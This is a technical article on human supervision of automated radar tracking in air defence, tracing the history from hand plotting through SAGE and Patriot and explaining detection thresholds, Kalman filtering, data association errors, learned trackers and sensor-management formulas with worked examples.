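# Human supervision of automated sensing and tracking in military and contested environments

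## From operating a radar to supervising a tracking system

In human supervision of automated sensing and tracking, software finds, follows and labels objects in the air, at sea or on the ground, while people set its goals, monitor its output and step in when they judge it wrong. Armed forces use this arrangement in air-defence batteries, warships and the command posts that coordinate them. Operators once found and followed objects themselves, with a radar screen and a pencil. They are now responsible for a picture that software has assembled, and they may have only minutes or seconds to question it. They often work in a contested environment, where an opponent tries to blind, deceive, overload or disconnect the sensors and their operators. A mistake can kill a friendly crew or a planeload of civilians, or it can let an attacker through.

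### One aircraft, from echo to decision

A sensor is any device that registers something about its surroundings, such as a radar, a camera or a sonar. For example, a radar's antenna might turn once every ten seconds while an aircraft 100 nautical miles away flies straight towards it at 480 knots. The radar sends out pulses of radio energy, and on one turn a faint echo comes back. The antenna's direction gives the bearing, and the echo's delay gives the range. A detection is a single report like this one, that something may be at a given place at a given moment. It may be an aircraft, but birds, rain and hillsides also return echoes.

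Ten seconds later, the antenna comes round again. The aircraft has moved about 1.3 nautical miles, and the radar receives a second echo. A person or program must now decide whether the two echoes came from the same object, a step known as association. After a few more turns, there are enough points to estimate a speed and heading and to predict where the next echo should fall. A track is this running estimate of one object's position and motion, built from successive detections. It is an inference, and it can be wrong if the person or program links echoes from different objects.

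The steps so far don't establish whose aircraft this is. Identification means the label on a track, such as friendly, unknown or hostile, together with the evidence for it. Some of that evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft identify themselves by replying to a radio signal. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves much less, because the transponder may be broken or switched off. The remaining evidence comes from flight plans, from the aircraft's height, speed and route, and from other units that have watched it for longer.

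Those units send their tracks and labels over a data link, a radio network such as Link 16, which NATO forces use. This creates a shared air picture, a single set of tracks and identities that every connected unit can see. A missile battery can therefore learn of an aircraft before its own radar detects it, but it can also receive a wrong label from another unit.

A person then has to decide whether to fire or hold. Engagement authority is the right to order fire at a target, and either a named person holds it or commanders delegate it under stated conditions. At 480 knots the aircraft covers eight nautical miles a minute, so it passes overhead twelve and a half minutes after the first echo. The useful time is shorter because the missile needs time to reach the aircraft, and trying to identify the aircraft has already taken some of the time.

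### Plotting by hand

In the 1940s, people did nearly all the work of tracking aircraft. *The Air Plotting Manual* (U.S. Navy, 1944) set out the routine. A radar operator reported bearing and range to a plotter, who marked the point on a chart of circles and spokes, wrote the time beside it and joined it to the previous point with a straight line. The plotter needed at least three points to work out a first course and speed. To get the speed quickly, the plotter could measure the distance covered in three minutes and multiply by twenty, so 12 nautical miles gave 240 knots. If the aircraft answered on IFF, the plotter wrote the code number beside its track. If an approaching raid faded from the screen, the plotter drew an arc for every minute that passed, to show how far it could have come.

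The Navy acknowledged that bearings from its search radars could be wrong by three degrees either way, so two successive readings might differ by six. An aircraft on a straight course often appeared on the chart as a zigzag. At a range of sixty nautical miles, six degrees is about six miles sideways, which is more than an aircraft at 240 knots covers in a minute.

Someone had to judge the aircraft's actual position from the zigzag. On carriers and some other large ships, the radar control officer did this, standing in front of a transparent board while plotters wrote backwards on the other side. He compared reports from several radars, gave most weight to the one he trusted, and allowed for the delay between screen and board. Each minute he drew an arrow showing the aircraft's most probable position and course. The Navy called this filtering. It was laborious, but an officer who did it throughout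 a watch would almost inevitably know which tracks rested on solid echoes and which were partly guesswork.

Air defence on land used the same materials. *Searching the Skies* (1997), a history of the American air-defence radars, describes regional centres where staff copied radar reports onto Plexiglas boards by hand and sent the results by telephone and teletype to headquarters in Colorado. There, airmen on scaffolds drew the bombers' progress in grease pencil on the back of an enormous board. On 16 April 1952, hundreds of pilots scrambled to their planes after reports of unidentified aircraft from Alaska and Maine. The alarm was false, and the planners had to admit that a commander who depended on telephones and teletype could not keep up with an air battle.

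### Why people could not keep up

Jet aircraft flew almost twice as fast as their wartime predecessors, and navies expected them to attack in large numbers and from every side. *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, Boslaugh's first-hand history of the US Navy's first shipboard digital command system, recounts two exercises that showed the consequences. In 1948 the Royal Navy found that its manual teams could plot about twelve simultaneous raids and assign defences to them. Above twenty, the teams could no longer cope, regardless of their size or experience. In 1950 the US Navy ran a similar exercise and compared the attack plans with its ships' records. A quarter of the attackers had never appeared on any ship's plot, and officers had assigned guns or fighters to only about three quarters of the rest, so little more than half of the attackers faced any defence. Boslaugh takes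 these figures from a 1991 book on the Aegis cruiser, and the Navy did not publicise the results at the time, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

Adding people could not solve this problem, because one person still had to read each position aloud and another had to hear it and write it down. Boslaugh quotes an Australian account in which an experienced operator could call out twelve contacts a minute. At that rate, an operator reporting twenty raids would update each one every hundred seconds, during which a jet at 480 knots travels more than thirteen miles.

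Adding radars did not help either, because each new set produced reports that somebody had to reconcile with all the others. By October 1945 Admiral King, the head of the US Navy, was complaining that the display of information was too slow and complicated for the human mind to grasp. The Air Force had the same trouble. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a study of one of its later control systems, cites tests indicating that passing reports by voice and plotting them by hand would not keep the air picture accurate in a large attack.

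The move from guns to missiles also increased the need for coordination. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the US Army on automated air defence, recall that anti-aircraft guns had needed little of it. A crew fired when it saw a threat to itself or its area, and relied on the volume of fire. Missiles cost too much to use that way. The aim became to have the best-placed unit fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker while fighters in the same sky stayed out of the way, and no single crew could work that out from its own screen.

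### What the machines took over

Calculation was the first part of tracking to pass from operators to machines. Boslaugh describes how, on the Navy's early missile ships, an operator still entered a target's position by hand several times, and an analogue computer then calculated the target's speed and predicted where it would go. These systems usually handled eight targets.

The major change came with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, whose first centre the US Air Force opened in New Jersey in June 1958. *Sage*, an account by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, engineers who worked on the system, describes how the computer received radar data over telephone lines and converted it to one frame of reference. The computer kept the position and velocity of every aircraft in its sector, handed tracks to the neighbouring centre when they crossed the boundary, and generated guidance for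 the interceptors. The main flow of data no longer depended on operators reporting by voice or plotters marking tracks by hand.

More than a hundred officers and airmen still worked in each centre. Everett and colleagues describe three kinds of work, of which they consider the last the most important: relaying the computer's results by telephone or radio, recognising certain patterns faster than the computers of the day could, and making tactical judgements such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. Most operators worked at consoles that showed a filtered selection of the computer's data. The computer could force an urgent display onto an operator's screen, and it could reject an operator's command, in which case a small second tube showed the reason.

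*Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture on SAGE, reproduces the narration of an Air Force film of the period that follows one raid through such a centre. The radars detect aircraft and the computer displays them as tracks. Operators in the surveillance section monitor all the traffic and pass the unidentified tracks to the identification section, which finds them hostile. Senior officers assess the threat and assign it to a weapons director. He decides to send fighters and hands the interception to an intercept director, who supervises while the computer's signals guide the pilots. The film was publicity, and its raid is an easy one. It covers identification in half a sentence and doesn't explain how the operators knew the aircraft were hostile, although SAGE's engineers had left that judgement to people.

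Boslaugh remembers that prospective captains came to his project office in 1962 and said they would take their new ships to sea with the Navy's computer system switched off. The office assured them that the system was an aid to their judgement and would never fire their weapons on its own.

Hawley and colleagues trace how the US Army's command systems went further in stages. Missile Mentor, the earlier of two computer-based systems that served between the late 1950s and the 1970s, let commanders send orders, status reports and intelligence over electronic data links, and kept the information they based their decisions on. Its successor, Missile Minder, also recommended which battery should engage which threat, and operators could let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically. Hawley and colleagues describe Missile Minder's functions only briefly and don't say how often crews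 used them.

The Patriot missile system, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, built this decision logic into the weapon itself. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that an operator must approve a launch in Patriot's semi-automatic mode and has a limited time to veto one in its automatic mode. The assurance that Boslaugh's office had given the captains therefore no longer applied to every system in service. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while running in automatic mode under an operator's supervision, but they also report an unacceptable number of engagements of friendly aircraft.

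### The job that remained

Engineers call the new job supervisory control. The operator sets goals and limits for an automated process, watches it, and intervenes when needed. The idea began with spacecraft. A controller on Earth cannot steer a distant vehicle by hand when signals take minutes or hours to arrive, so Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed dividing control between people on the ground and systems on board. In his scheme, which Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence, the operator uses one computer, which accepts commands and gives advice. That computer communicates with a second, which runs the process. In normal operation the operator has no direct contact with the second computer or the process.

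Sheridan found that people in such posts keep the same five tasks across very different systems. In an air-defence post they might look like this:

- Plan: choose what the system should achieve, for instance which base to protect first when there are too few missiles for all of them.
- Instruct (Sheridan's word is "teach"): put the plan into the machine by changing its mode or its settings, for instance by entering the corridor that friendly aircraft will use on their way home.
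- Monitor: divide attention among the displays and check that the system is behaving as it should.
- Intervene: send new commands, or take direct control, when something is wrong, such as a label that does not fit the track.
- Learn: build up from experience a better idea of how the system will behave next time.

The tasks run on different timescales. The crew monitors continuously, usually ends an intervention by giving new instructions, and uses what it learns from one event to plan for the next.

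The supervisor handles far more aircraft than the plotter of 1944 did, but does far less work on each one. Hawley and colleagues describe a change from operating a system against a single threat, or several in turn, to managing a pool of resources against an enemy's whole air attack. In their account, the two roles can be combined. A Patriot crew can hand more work to the computer in the middle of a battle by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode, and can later switch back. They also think a good system lets the supervisor handle a single difficult track manually.

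How well a person can do that depends on what the rest of the shift has been like. Cummings and colleagues define supervisory control as a process in which the operator interacts intermittently with the computer. The plotter had to work continuously, because the track existed only because he kept drawing it. Hawley and colleagues identify two problems from research on people in supervisory jobs. The first is loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The second is the decay of the operator's skills at tasks the machine now performs.

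## How an automated tracker works and where an operator can intervene

The radar control officer of 1944 compared each new plot with the place where he expected the aircraft to be, then drew his arrow somewhere between the two. An automated tracker makes the same comparison for every track on every scan, which for a rotating radar means every turn of the antenna. Designers fix its formulas in advance, and the operator usually sees only the resulting symbol. Some errors are visible in that symbol, but others produce a smooth, steady track that follows the wrong aircraft.

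### From echo to displayed track

The chain begins with a detection threshold, the strength an echo must exceed before the software reports it. Receiver noise sometimes exceeds it, as does clutter, the unwanted echoes from sea, land and weather. If each cell of the radar's coverage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on each scan, a radar with 100,000 cells produces about a hundred false detections per scan. In *Survey of Radar Signal Processing*, written for the US Naval Research Laboratory, Trunk (1977) concluded that an automatic detector makes no sense without a tracker.

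A higher threshold removes false detections, but it also removes weak echoes from small or distant aircraft. To hold the false alarm rate constant, one widely used method sets the threshold in proportion to the average echo strength in neighbouring cells. This works best where the clutter is even. Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* that the method can let many false alarms through over a rough sea.

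Detectors also tend not to use the tracker's output. Willett, Niu and Bar-Shalom (2001), in *Integration of Bayes Detection with Target Tracking*, observed that information in a standard system flows only from detector to tracker. They looked at varying the detection threshold according to the aircraft's predicted position. Lowering the threshold around that position should help the tracker hold an aircraft whose signal is fading, but it also makes noise more likely to sustain a track after the aircraft has gone.

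At this step an operator may be able to raise the threshold or mask a patch of heavy clutter. An aircraft whose return is below the threshold does not appear unless the console can also display the raw radar picture.

A detection that fits no existing track opens a tentative one, which the tracker confirms only if later detections support it. *Target Tracking*, a university lecture course by Orguner, describes two ways to decide when to confirm a track: counting the detections within a set number of scans, or keeping a running score. Under a rule of three detections in five scans, the first detection needs two more within the next four scans. If the radar detects an aircraft on 80% of scans, this rule confirms its track 97% of the time. For a weak target that the radar detects on 40% of scans, the figure is 52%. If noise puts a false detection in the right place on 5% of scans, the rule confirms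 a false track 1.4% of the time. Relaxing the rule to two in five would raise the weak target's chance of confirmation to 87% and the false track's to 19%.

A radar that turns once every ten seconds needs 20 to 40 seconds after the first detection to confirm a track under the three-in-five rule. In that time, an aircraft at 480 knots covers 2.7 to 5.3 nautical miles. Systems typically hide tentative tracks from the operator until they are confirmed. According to Radartutorial's *Track Initiation*, this keeps false tracks off the screen but delays the first report.

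An operator who can see the raw echo may be able to start a track by hand. For merchant ships, *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995), from the United Nations' shipping agency, IMO, provides for both manual and automatic selection of targets. If selection is automatic, the user should receive a description of the criteria. If the aid tracks only some of the targets on the display, it should mark which ones. Otherwise, a navigator could easily mistake an untracked echo for a tracked one.

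### Prediction, gate and update

For a confirmed track, the tracker first predicts where the aircraft will be on the next scan. The simplest model assumes constant velocity, so the predicted position is the last estimate plus velocity multiplied by elapsed time. Aircraft turn and accelerate, so the tracker also keeps a variance, which measures how far off the prediction is likely to be. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error.

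Take an aircraft with the label "friendly" and consider only its range. The tracker predicts it at 10.0 km with a variance $P$ of 0.09 km², a standard deviation of 0.3 km. The radar's measurements have a variance $R$ of 0.16 km², a standard deviation of 0.4 km. The difference between a measurement and the prediction is the innovation, and its variance is the sum of the two:

$$S = P + R = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$$

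The standard deviation of the innovation is therefore 0.5 km. The tracker uses this value to set a gate around the prediction and ignores detections outside the gate. If the gate extends three standard deviations on either side, the tracker considers only detections between 8.5 and 11.5 km.

Suppose that one detection falls in the gate, at 10.4 km. The tracker attaches it to the track and corrects the estimate by means of a Kalman filter, the standard method of combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. The gain $K$ is the fraction of the innovation that the filter accepts:

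$$K = \frac{P}{S} = \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.36$$

$$\text{new estimate} = 10.0 + 0.36 \times (10.4 - 10.0) = 10.144 \text{ km}$$

$$\text{new variance} = (1 - K)P = 0.64 \times 0.09 = 0.0576 \text{ km}^2$$

The estimate moves about a third of the way towards the detection, because the prediction was more precise than the measurement. Its standard deviation drops from 0.3 to 0.24 km. McMillan and Lim (1990), in *Data Association Algorithms for Multiple Target Tracking*, a report for Canada's defence department, give the full version, which handles position and velocity together:

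$$S = HPH^{T} + R, \qquad K = PH^{T}S^{-1}$$

Here $P$ and $R$ are tables of variances, and the matrix $H$ picks out the quantities the radar measures. A measurement of position then also corrects the estimate of speed.

Operators can rarely adjust these numbers, which depend on how sharply the designers expected aircraft to manoeuvre. If the designers allowed for too little manoeuvring, the predicted variance is too small, the gain is low and the gate is tight. An aircraft that turns hard then leaves its own gate. Its old track carries straight on, and the tracker starts a new, unlabelled track on the same aircraft. The visible signs are a track with no recent detections and a new one close beside it. An operator who notices them can delete the old track and move its label to the new one.

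### When two aircraft share a gate

A second aircraft, which has no track yet, enters the same gate, and the radar detects it at 9.7 km. The tracker now has two candidate detections, and it compares them by dividing the square of each innovation by $S$. The friendly aircraft's own detection, at 10.4 km, scores 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. The second aircraft's scores 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, which makes it the nearer of the two.

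Nearest-neighbour association treats the nearer detection as the true one, so the estimate becomes 10.0 − 0.36 × 0.3, or 9.892 km. The tracker doesn't use the detection at 10.4 km for this update, but starts a tentative track from it. If the tracker keeps following the second aircraft, the "friendly" label moves to that aircraft. The aircraft originally labelled friendly then appears as an unknown once its new track is confirmed.

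The wrong estimate lies only 0.25 km from the correct one, about one standard deviation, so nobody would notice the error on a screen, even though the identity is completely wrong. The variance doesn't reveal the error either. Its formula does not contain the measurement, so it falls to 0.0576 km² whether the match was right or wrong. A wrong match also makes the next prediction less accurate, which makes another wrong match likely. McMillan and Lim thought a nearest-neighbour tracker was unlikely ever to recover from a wrong match.

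In clutter, wrong matches can outnumber correct ones. *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters* (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996) derives formulas for the chance that the nearest detection is the true one, a false one or missing. In the example that Li and Bar-Shalom call typical for two-dimensional tracking, the radar detects the target on 70% of scans and clutter puts an average of 2.8 false detections in the gate. With those values, the formulas give a correct match on 44% of scans, a false one on 54% and no detection on 2%. On about half of the scans with a false match, the radar has missed the target and the tracker picks up clutter instead. With no clutter and no neighbours there are no false matches, so a tracker's record in easy conditions is a poor guide to how it will perform in crowded ones.

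Most practical versions of the method consider all tracks at once. The version McMillan and Lim describe allows each detection to update only one track and looks for the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. If the second aircraft has its own track, predicted at 9.5 km with the same variance, the correct pairing totals 0.80 and the swapped pairing 3.60, so the tracker chooses correctly. But if the aircraft are crossing and the second track's prediction is 10.1 km, the correct pairing totals 1.28 and the swapped pairing 0.72, so the tracker confuses the two aircraft. Both tracks continue and appear normal, but each has the other's label.

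Additional information can keep the tracks apart. Muehe (1978), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, listed several kinds, including height, transponder identity, echo strength and speed towards or away from the radar. If the stranger flies 2 km below the friendly aircraft and the innovation in height has a standard deviation of 0.5 km, the height difference alone adds 16 to the stranger's score and puts it outside a three-standard-deviation gate. Muehe cautioned that nobody yet had enough experience with automatic tracking to say how well these measures would work in dense traffic.

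Another approach is to weight the detections instead of choosing one. *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1975) introduced a filter that weights each detection by the probability that it came from the target. In the example, if one of the two detections must be right, the probabilities are 46.5% for 10.4 km and 53.5% for 9.7 km. The filter averages the innovations with those weights, and the estimate barely moves, to 10.009 km. Including the disagreement between the two candidates raises the variance from 0.058 to 0.073 km², which reflects some of the doubt about which one is right. The drawback is that wrong detections routinely influence the track. When two aircraft fly side by side, both tracks use both detections and can drift together into the gap between the aircraft.

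Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones the choice by keeping both versions of events and predicting from each until later scans make one improbable. *Addressing Track Hypothesis Coalescence in Sequential -Best Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Palkki, Lanterman and Blair, 2011) calls it the generally preferred technique in clutter because it is more accurate than methods that decide after each scan. However, the number of hypotheses grows quickly. With two detections in the gate, a track can continue in three ways, since neither detection may be right, and five such scans give 243 hypotheses. McMillan and Lim describe a case with two known targets and three detections where a single scan gives 28. The software therefore has to discard improbable hypotheses, and it sometimes discards the correct one.

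| Method | Estimated range | Variance (km²) | Likely display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 9.892 km | 0.058 | A "friendly" track heading for the wrong aircraft |
| Probabilistic | 10.009 km | 0.073 | A "friendly" track between the two aircraft |
| Multiple hypothesis | 9.892 km (53.5%) or 10.144 km (46.5%) | 0.058 in each version | The likelier version, here the wrong one |

McMillan and Lim recognized that if a weapon crew has to fire before the tracker has resolved its competing hypotheses, there may be no single best answer. They suggested always showing the most probable hypothesis. This gives the crew something to act on, but unless the display also shows the runner-up, the crew cannot distinguish a lead of 53.5 to 46.5 from certainty. When later evidence reverses the order, a track may jump, or a label may move from one aircraft to another between scans.

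Association is therefore the hardest step for the operator to intervene in. A console may let the operator exchange two labels or reattach a track to another echo, but the operator first has to suspect a swap. The best clues come from data other than the track's position: an abrupt change of height or speed as two tracks cross, or an IFF reply that no longer comes from the aircraft labelled friendly. IMO accepted the technology's limits at sea and requires continuous tracking only "provided the target is not subject to target swap".

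### Stale and duplicate tracks

When no detection falls in the gate, the tracker moves the symbol to the predicted position and waits for the next scan. Engineers call this coasting. It keeps the track from vanishing every time the radar misses an echo, but the symbol then shows only where the aircraft would be if its motion had not changed. After three missed scans, or 30 seconds, the symbol of an aircraft flying at 480 knots has moved four nautical miles. If the aircraft turned 90 degrees just after its last detection, it is now 5.7 nautical miles from its symbol.

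The variance of the prediction grows with every missed scan, and the gate widens with it. If the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 km², the gate in the example reaches 1.9 km either side instead of 1.5. A wider gate helps the tracker find the aircraft again, but also makes it more likely to pick up a different one. If that happens, the stale track resumes on the new aircraft under its old label, and the display shows the track as recovered.

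Deletion rules limit coasting, usually by a number of missed scans or a minimum score. A short limit breaks one flight into several tracks that each need a new label, while a long one clutters the screen with tracks of aircraft that have landed or left. Gertz's (1977) design for tracking transponder replies had separate procedures for swapped codes, coasted tracks and false tracks, which suggests that engineers already recognized them as different faults. An operator can usually drop a track by hand, or hold one that the software is about to delete. To do either sensibly, the operator needs to know how long ago the last real detection was, which a symbol moving at a steady speed doesn't show.

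When several sensors watch the same aircraft, each may build its own track, and software must test whether two tracks are close enough to be one object. If each track has the variance of 0.0576 km² from the example and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 0.34 km. If one radar's bearings are out by half a degree, its tracks at 60 nautical miles are displaced by almost 1 km. That is just inside a limit of three standard deviations, so the software merges the tracks. At one degree the displacement is 1.9 km and the test fails. The screen then shows two aircraft where there is one, perhaps one marked friendly and the other unknown. Neither track is noisy, and neither filter's variance includes the misalignment. A looser test would merge these duplicates, but it would also merge the tracks of separate aircraft flying in close formation.

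Delay has a similar effect. If a track arrives over a data link ten seconds late, an aircraft flying at 480 knots appears 1.3 nautical miles behind its true position, unless the receiving system uses the time of the measurement to project the position forward. Operators can merge or separate tracks where the console allows it. They can spot duplicates because they move in parallel, although so do the tracks of two aircraft in formation. Wrongly merged tracks are harder to spot because the console shows only one symbol, which the operator has little reason to question.

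### Attaching an identity

McIntyre (1998), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Sensor Management and Scheduling*, describes the fusion of data from several sensors as an effort to refine estimates of an object's position and identity. He divides tracked objects into those that the system has identified and those that it has not. The system may therefore track an aircraft accurately without identifying it, or identify it correctly while its estimated position is off by miles. More radar measurements will normally reduce the position error, but they may not help identify the aircraft, since a friendly and a hostile fighter can fly the same course at the same speed.

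Many systems assign identities using human-written rules. A simple set might label an aircraft friendly if it gives a correct IFF reply, assumed friendly if it keeps to an agreed corridor at the agreed height and speed, and suspect if it does neither and heads for a defended area. An operator can check each condition against the screen and override the result. In some systems a supervisor can also change the rules, for instance by moving a corridor. The weakness is that a rule assigns the same label whether the evidence barely meets the condition or meets it easily.

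Probabilities can express that difference. Suppose that 90 of every 100 aircraft in an area are friendly, that 5% of the friendly ones fail to answer on IFF, and that none of the other ten answers. On average, 14.5 aircraft would then be silent, 4.5 of them friendly. A silent aircraft would therefore have a 31% chance of being friendly, and a rule that labelled every silent aircraft "hostile" would be wrong that often. The calculation depends on the assumed shares, which can change within hours as squadrons take off or civil traffic is diverted.

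A learned classifier replaces the written rules with numerical weights. A program adjusts these weights using examples of known type until the classifier can assign the right class from speed, height, manoeuvres or the shape of the echo. The classifier can use combinations of these features that no rule-writer thought of. But it gives the operator less to check, because a score of 0.8 for "fighter" comes with no condition to compare with the screen. A classifier trained only on airliners, fighters and helicopters will sort a balloon into one of those three classes, unless the designers have added a way to reject unfamiliar objects.

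The system normally stores the label with a track number, whichever method produced it. After a swap, the label is false even though the original identification was sound. Other units may receive the false label over the data link and send it back, and a system that doesn't record where labels came from can count the returned label as independent confirmation. Operators can correct a label, ask for another IFF reply or request a visual check. These remedies work well when a track already looks doubtful, but a mislabelled friend or an undetected swap gives operators no reason to use them.

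### What learned detectors and trackers change

Neural networks are now replacing parts of the chain before identification. Sweeney and colleagues, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, replaced the detection threshold with a transformer, a network that can relate each part of the radar picture to all the others. They compared it with the usual adaptive threshold in simulated sea clutter, feeding the output of both detectors to the same tracker. Each run had 50 radar pictures and three moving targets, with average echoes about two to six times as strong as the clutter.

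The transformer gave lower tracking error at every target strength. The gap was widest for the weakest targets, where the conventional detector rarely found all three, even when the tracker was given their starting positions in advance. With no targets present, the two systems produced false tracks at about the same rate when they had to find starting positions themselves, but the conventional system produced fewer when the tracker was given those positions. The transformer took 0.66 seconds per picture, compared with 0.27 for the conventional system, but that is still fast enough for a radar with a ten-second scan.

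These results come from favorable conditions. Sweeney and colleagues trained the network on 12,000 simulated pictures. About a quarter contained no target, and the rest had targets of the same three strengths used in the test. The test targets also stayed well apart, so association was never difficult. Real seas may differ from the simulated one. When a track begins, their design also gives a detection with a higher confidence score a higher starting probability. This brings real targets onto the screen sooner, but it would do the same for a false alarm with a high confidence score.

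*Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) goes further, with a network that handles prediction, association, update and deletion together. It was tested on 150 simulated sequences with up to 16 targets and an average of 5 to 15 false detections per scan. The error scores in the table (lower is better) combine position error with penalties for missed and false targets. The second score also penalises a track that switches from one target to another.

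| Tracker | Error | Error with switches | Milliseconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Dai's network | 0.88 | 1.00 | 31 |
| PMBM (classical) | 1.07 | 1.18 | 81 |
| GLMB (classical) | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1,615 |
| Track-MT3 (earlier network) | 1.09 | 1.44 | 117 |
| Multiple hypothesis (classical) | 1.59 | 1.68 | 89 |

PMBM and GLMB are statistical trackers that estimate how many objects exist and where they are. The simulated scans came every 100 milliseconds, so GLMB and Track-MT3 could not have kept up on the single processor thread that Liu and Dai used. Multiple-hypothesis tracking performed poorly, but this does not refute Palkki and colleagues, because Liu and Dai capped it at eight hypotheses, far fewer than the 28 that McMillan and Lim reached in one scan. But the classical trackers had the true detection rates, noise levels and clutter rates, which no crew has in the field.

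In the most crowded setting, the network's lead over Track-MT3 nearly disappeared (1.65 against 1.68). The remaining lead came from more accurate positions. The network did slightly worse on missed and false targets, which matter more to a supervisor than a slightly better position.

Liu and Dai also removed parts of their network to see what each contributed. Performance fell most when they dropped the constraint that a detection should go to only one track. The error with switches rose from 1.00 to 1.66, and in the crowded setting the penalty for false targets rose more than fivefold. The learned tracker therefore still depends heavily on a rule that McMillan and Lim were using in 1990. It also shares a weakness with probabilistic association, because it combines all the possible matches into a single estimate after every scan. Liu and Dai name long periods of ambiguity as its main limitation.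 If two aircraft fly close together for minutes, for example, the network has no alternative set of matches to return to when they separate.

A learned tracker changes where an operator can intervene. With a three-in-five rule, anyone with access to the detections can count them and see why a track appeared. Liu and Dai's network keeps or drops a track according to a learned probability that the object exists, and they chose the cut-offs on a separate set of simulated sequences before the test. A supervisor could still raise or lower a cut-off, but would need trials to learn the effect, because the cut-off does not correspond to a number of detections.

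## Directing many sensors through software

A tracker can use only the detections it receives. The rotating radar in the earlier examples sweeps the whole sky every ten seconds, so nobody has to choose where it points. A drone's camera, a telescope or a radar with a steerable beam covers only a small area at a time, and objects elsewhere move unobserved. Sensor management means deciding where each sensor points, in which mode and for how long. Operators used to do this sensor by sensor. When software does it, the supervisor influences the picture mainly through the priorities and limits the software applies.

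### A loop that looks for gaps

American forces have traditionally planned the use of reconnaissance aircraft, drones and satellites on a 24-hour cycle and improvised when something urgent came up. *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management* (Newman and DeSena, 2013) describes a prototype from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that revises its plan every few seconds. The software runs in a closed loop in which it estimates what is still uncertain, assigns a value to each possible observation, directs the sensors, updates its estimates with the results, and starts again.

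For an object that already has a track, the uncertainty comes from the track's variance and from the probabilities of its possible labels. Places where the sensors have found nothing need another measure, so the prototype adds pseudo-tracks, which are placeholders for objects that might be there. Suppose the designers put the chance of an undetected vehicle at a crossroads at 20%, and a camera that would spot one nine times in ten sees nothing. The prototype's formula cuts the chance to a tenth of its value, or 2%. The figure then climbs back, because a vehicle could arrive after the camera has turned away. If the designers choose a time constant of ten minutes, the chance after $t$ minutes is

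$$p(t) = 0.20 - (0.20 - 0.02)\,e^{-t/10}$$

After ten minutes it is back to 13%, and another look at the crossroads has regained most of its value. Whoever chooses the 20% and the ten minutes therefore helps determine how often the camera returns.

To assign the sensors, the software compares plans that meet limits on fuel, no-fly zones and lines of sight. It usually can't check every possible plan, because there are far too many, so it searches for a good one and stops when time runs out. The plan the supervisor sees may therefore not be the best one available.

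Newman and DeSena's laboratory compared the loop with fixed patrol routes in simulations with two airborne sensors and three ground targets. The loop raised the share of time the sensors tracked the first target from 46% to 50%, the second from 42% to 45%, and the third, which was remote and hard to cover from the fixed routes, from 24% to 42%. Most of the gain came from reacting to the third target. An operator free to redirect the sensors might have achieved some of it too, but the simulations did not include one.

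### What a look is worth

The formula that scores each plan is called an objective function. A common choice is expected information gain, the amount by which a look should reduce uncertainty on average. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, $H$, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected gain is the entropy now minus the entropy after the look, averaged over the results that the look might produce:

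$$G = H_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{E}[H_{\text{after}}]$$

Imagine that a surveillance aircraft has time for one look. The first candidate is an airliner a long way off, which everyone accepts is civil. No sensor has seen it for some time, and the standard deviation of its estimated range has grown to 2 km. The look would measure the range with a standard deviation of 0.4 km, so the Kalman update would cut the variance from 4 to 0.154 km². For errors of this kind, the gain is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

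$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{4}{0.154} = 2.35 \text{ bits}$$

The second candidate is an aircraft approaching the base. Its track is good, with a variance of 0.09 km², but it is as likely to be hostile as friendly. If the look identifies the aircraft correctly 95% of the time, it reduces the entropy of the label from 1 bit to 0.29, a gain of 0.71 bits. The better range estimate adds 0.32 bits, for a total of 1.04 when the unrounded values are added.

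Software that maximises information gain would point a sensor at the airliner, even though the commander needs to know about the other aircraft. This will happen often, because the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit of information, while a fix on a neglected track can give several bits.

One correction is to multiply each gain by a priority. The ranking reverses once the approaching aircraft has more than 2.3 times the airliner's priority. Newman and DeSena's prototype uses weighted gains like these to route the aircraft, but it uses risk to point the sensors. An operator assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, and the software selects the look that should reduce the expected penalty most. Suppose misidentifying the approaching aircraft carries a penalty of 100 either way, and a look lowers the expected penalty from 50 to 5, a reduction of 45. If the penalty for a wrong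 airliner position is 1, a look at the airliner can reduce the expected penalty by at most 1.

### Putting users' needs into the formula

In *Automatic Sensor Management* (2008), van Valkenburg-van Haarst, van Norden and Bolderheij argued that naval sensors required more and more technical knowledge while budget cuts left crews smaller and less well trained. They proposed a risk-based sensor manager for warships with three stages, which construct a task, choose a sensor for it and tune that sensor.

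The first stage calculates the risk an object poses from attributes such as position, speed and identity. It then shifts each attribute by its uncertainty to see how far the risk moves. Suppose an unknown ship has a risk of 40, and the shifts change it by 3 for position, 4 for speed and 12 for identity. The uncertainty in the risk is

$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 12^2} = 13$$

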